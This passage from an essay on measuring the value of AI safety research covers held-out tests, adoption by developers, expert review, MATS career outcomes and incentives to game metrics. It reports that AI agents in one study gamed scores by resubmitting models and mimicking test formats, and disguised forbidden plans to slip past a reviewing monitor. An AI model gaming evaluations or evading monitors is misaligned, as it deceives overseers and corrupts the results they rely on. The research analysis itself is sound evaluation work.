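The earlier experiment also shows that results from a single test may not hold elsewhere. The agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the weak and strong models, compared with 23% for two researchers who spent seven days on existing methods. On new data, the agents' best method closed 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in coding, according to Import AI's *Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement disappeared in production.

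### Why the last test must be new

Trying many methods inflates the best score even if nobody cheats. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the winner for each failure was the best of about 150. If 150 methods are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 8 points too high on average. A fresh test removes this advantage, because the random error that raised the winner's first score doesn't carry over.

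Chen and colleagues also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training. But Sonnet had used the same kind of automated audit to choose its methods, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen data.

Some agents cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, and in 10 it wrote training data that copied the format of a test. Some agents also tried to disguise forbidden plans to get them past the program that reviewed their methods. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, but the monitor may have missed others.

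This measure works only for failures that someone already knows how to test. It doesn't cover dangers that first appear in a more capable model, or only after days of work. The study also didn't check whether the improvements would last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

### Adoption by developers and regulators

Adoption means a developer, standards body or regulator has used a project's results. An evaluator can look for those results in system cards, safety policies, technical standards and rules, then ask the people who wrote those documents what they relied on.

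Being named in a document is a weak form of adoption. A developer running the test itself is better evidence, and a result that changes what the developer releases is better still. A rule that requires every developer to use a method could have the largest effect, if someone enforces it. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was mentioned in two letters from members of Congress within about two weeks, but neither letter required anyone to change anything.

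Anthropic's work on auditing agents can be traced from research to practical use. One of its agents held hundreds of conversations with test models in parallel and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Anthropic then used the agent to examine Claude 4 before release and described some of the findings in the system card. But Anthropic invented the method, so its adoption is much less informative than adoption by a competitor with no stake in the method's success.

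Adoption also doesn't show how well a method works or what it is good at. Petri, a tool for automated audits, supplied one of the main tests in the study by Chen and colleagues. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of conversations from Petri, its success rate was 30.9%, slightly below the 35.5% it achieved with chat alone. But Petri was better at finding certain behaviours. The investigator recognised excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri and 17 without it.

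Developers may also adopt a test because it makes them look good. The bias benchmark BBQ includes one set of questions only as a comparison, and scores on that set had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind still used the set as a measure of safety. If funders reward adoption, researchers have a reason to design tests that make developers look good. It would help to count only cases where a method led a developer to fix something or delay a release, though developers often keep such decisions private.

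### Expert judgement after the fact

Experts can judge work that has no score, such as a new theory or advice to a government. A structured judgement uses the same written questions for every project and records each expert's answers before the group discusses them. This makes it easier to tell whether a project succeeded or was favoured by friends on the panel.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks in detail, using the same set of questions for each. After the first 160, further batches of 10 to 15 revealed no new patterns. Of the 210 benchmarks, 66% didn't explicitly specify which risk they were meant to uncover, and 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of yes-or-no outcomes, which can give a trivial failure the same weight as a disastrous one. Counting citations or users wouldn't reveal either problem.

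To judge a grant, experts also need to estimate the counterfactual. One way is to ask how likely it is that someone else would have produced the result within a year:

credit = value of the result × (1 − chance that it would have happened anyway).

Suppose three experts agree that a result is worth $2 million but put the chance that it would have happened without the grant at 20%, 50% and 80%. They would credit the grant with $1.6 million, $1 million and $400,000. A funder should publish both the $1 million average and the fourfold range, which is just as important because it shows how little the experts know about what would have happened without the grant. If the grant only brought the result forward, the experts should estimate the value of having it earlier, as Manifund did when it credited its Timaeus grant with speeding up research by months.

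Such a review would cost $1,800 if three experts each spent four hours on it at $150 an hour. That is 0.36% of a $500,000 grant but 25% of a $7,200 grant, so a funder of small grants should review only a random sample of them.

Hindsight is a serious problem because a project that succeeded tends to look as if it was bound to succeed. The funder can reduce this bias by writing down its forecasts when it makes the grant, including what it would expect to happen without the grant. Grantees can still influence the evaluation by choosing which results to show or suggesting sympathetic experts. The funder should choose the experts itself and include failed projects, though it can't entirely avoid conflicts of interest in such a small field.

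### Careers started

Training programmes can count the people who go on to work in AI safety. MATS, which Coefficient Giving supported early on, had trained 446 fellows in four years when it advertised its summer 2026 cohort. It reported that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded safety start-ups.

For the 2026 cohort, each fellow received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. Ignoring housing, staff and other costs, that is $27,000 per fellow, or $33,750 for each one who ends up in the field if the 80% holds. But some fellows would have entered the field anyway. If 60 in every 100 would have, the programme would add only 20 careers, at $135,000 each. The 60% is invented, but the share who would have entered anyway affects the cost per added career more than any likely error in the programme's accounts.

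The true figure could be high even if MATS taught its fellows nothing, because it chooses people who already look promising. About 2,200 people applied for around 120 places in summer 2026, according to MATS's analysis of its alumni.

People also choose whether to respond to surveys, which can bias the results. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 72 of them (46%) replied, and 78% of those were working on alignment. The share among all alumni would be 36% if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, and 90% if all of them were. Three respondents were working on capabilities, including two who helped to train models at Anthropic. Whether to count them as successes, failures or neither depends on how the funder thinks such people affect safety.

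A 2025 survey received 123 replies, which MATS warns came mostly from engaged and successful alumni. The survey also reports that, of 18 people from one recent cohort, 94% worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the data contain a mistake, so neither figure is safe to use when calculating output per dollar.

The survey's answers about what helped are more informative. Alumni most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Skills make someone a better researcher, but a stronger CV may only help them win a job that another good candidate would have taken, in which case the field gains little.

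MATS could estimate its real effect from its own admissions data. In the track for experimental research, it scores applicants and sends about the top 600 to a final stage, where mentors choose whom to accept. It could compare the later careers of people ranked just above and just below 600th. But few people near that cutoff would win a place, so MATS would need to combine many cohorts to detect an effect. Following a random sample of people on the waiting list, or drawing lots for a few places, would give an answer sooner.

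If funders paid for careers started, programmes would have a reason to accept people who already had job offers. They could also use a broad definition of safety work or count short contracts as careers. A funder can limit this by fixing the definition in advance and checking careers after one and three years. It should still value people who leave research for government or start something new, even if they don't fit the definition.

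### Why large awards make gaming worthwhile

Researchers have more reason to game a measure when more money depends on it. Gaming pays if

size of award × increase in chance of winning > cost of gaming.

Suppose a team can spend $40,000 tuning its method to a test, which raises its chance of winning an award from 20% to 40% without making any model safer. If the award is $100,000, the extra chance is worth $20,000, which is less than the tuning costs. If the award is $5 million, the extra chance is worth $1 million, or 25 times the cost. A test that is useful for awarding small grants can therefore be a poor basis for awarding large ones.

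A large award can make the measure unreliable even if most teams stay honest, because teams that tune their methods to the measure will win more often, grow faster and apply again with a better record. Ren and colleagues warn of a milder version, in which researchers describe ordinary capabilities work as safety research to appeal to funders. They can do this without lying, because much of that work does raise a safety score.

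Using several measures makes gaming less profitable. If the funder in the example prepares three separate tests and picks one at random after the work is finished, tuning for one of them helps only a third of the time, so the award at which tuning starts to pay rises from $200,000 to $600,000. A $5 million award is still far above that, so hidden tests aren't enough on their own. The funder could also base only a $100,000 bonus on the score and the rest of the award on a wider review, including an attempt by outsiders to break the result.

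Small awards don't remove the problem if people care about the score for other reasons, such as reputation. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues had no money at stake, only instructions to improve their scores, and some still looked for shortcuts.

### Matching the measure to the work

Funders should take care not to favour work because it is easier to measure. A new training method can be scored within days, while a theory may take years to prove useful or wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that alignment research by AI agents could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Difficult theory by people can also look convincing and contain errors that nobody notices. When errors are this hard to notice, agreement among experts is weak evidence, especially if they all learned the subject from the same sources.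 It therefore makes sense to pay at least one of them to look for a fatal mistake.

The times below are rough estimates of how long a funder would wait for a first useful result after the work begins to produce something.

| Type of work | Most suitable measures | Time to a first result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Expert judgement, then use by other researchers | 2–5 years | Experts may share the same mistake |
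| Interpretability | Blind audits with and without the new tool | Weeks to months | Planted flaws may differ from natural ones |
| Evaluation | Correlation with capability, then adoption by developers | Weeks for the correlation, 6–24 months for adoption | Developers may prefer tests that flatter them |
| Mitigation | Failures reduced on unseen tests, with a correction for capability | Days to months | Covers only failures that someone can already test |
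| Governance | Adoption in rules and standards, with expert estimates of the counterfactual | 1–5 years | Many people influence the same rule |
| Training | Careers of participants compared with those of similar applicants | 1–3 years | Programmes choose people who might have succeeded anyway |
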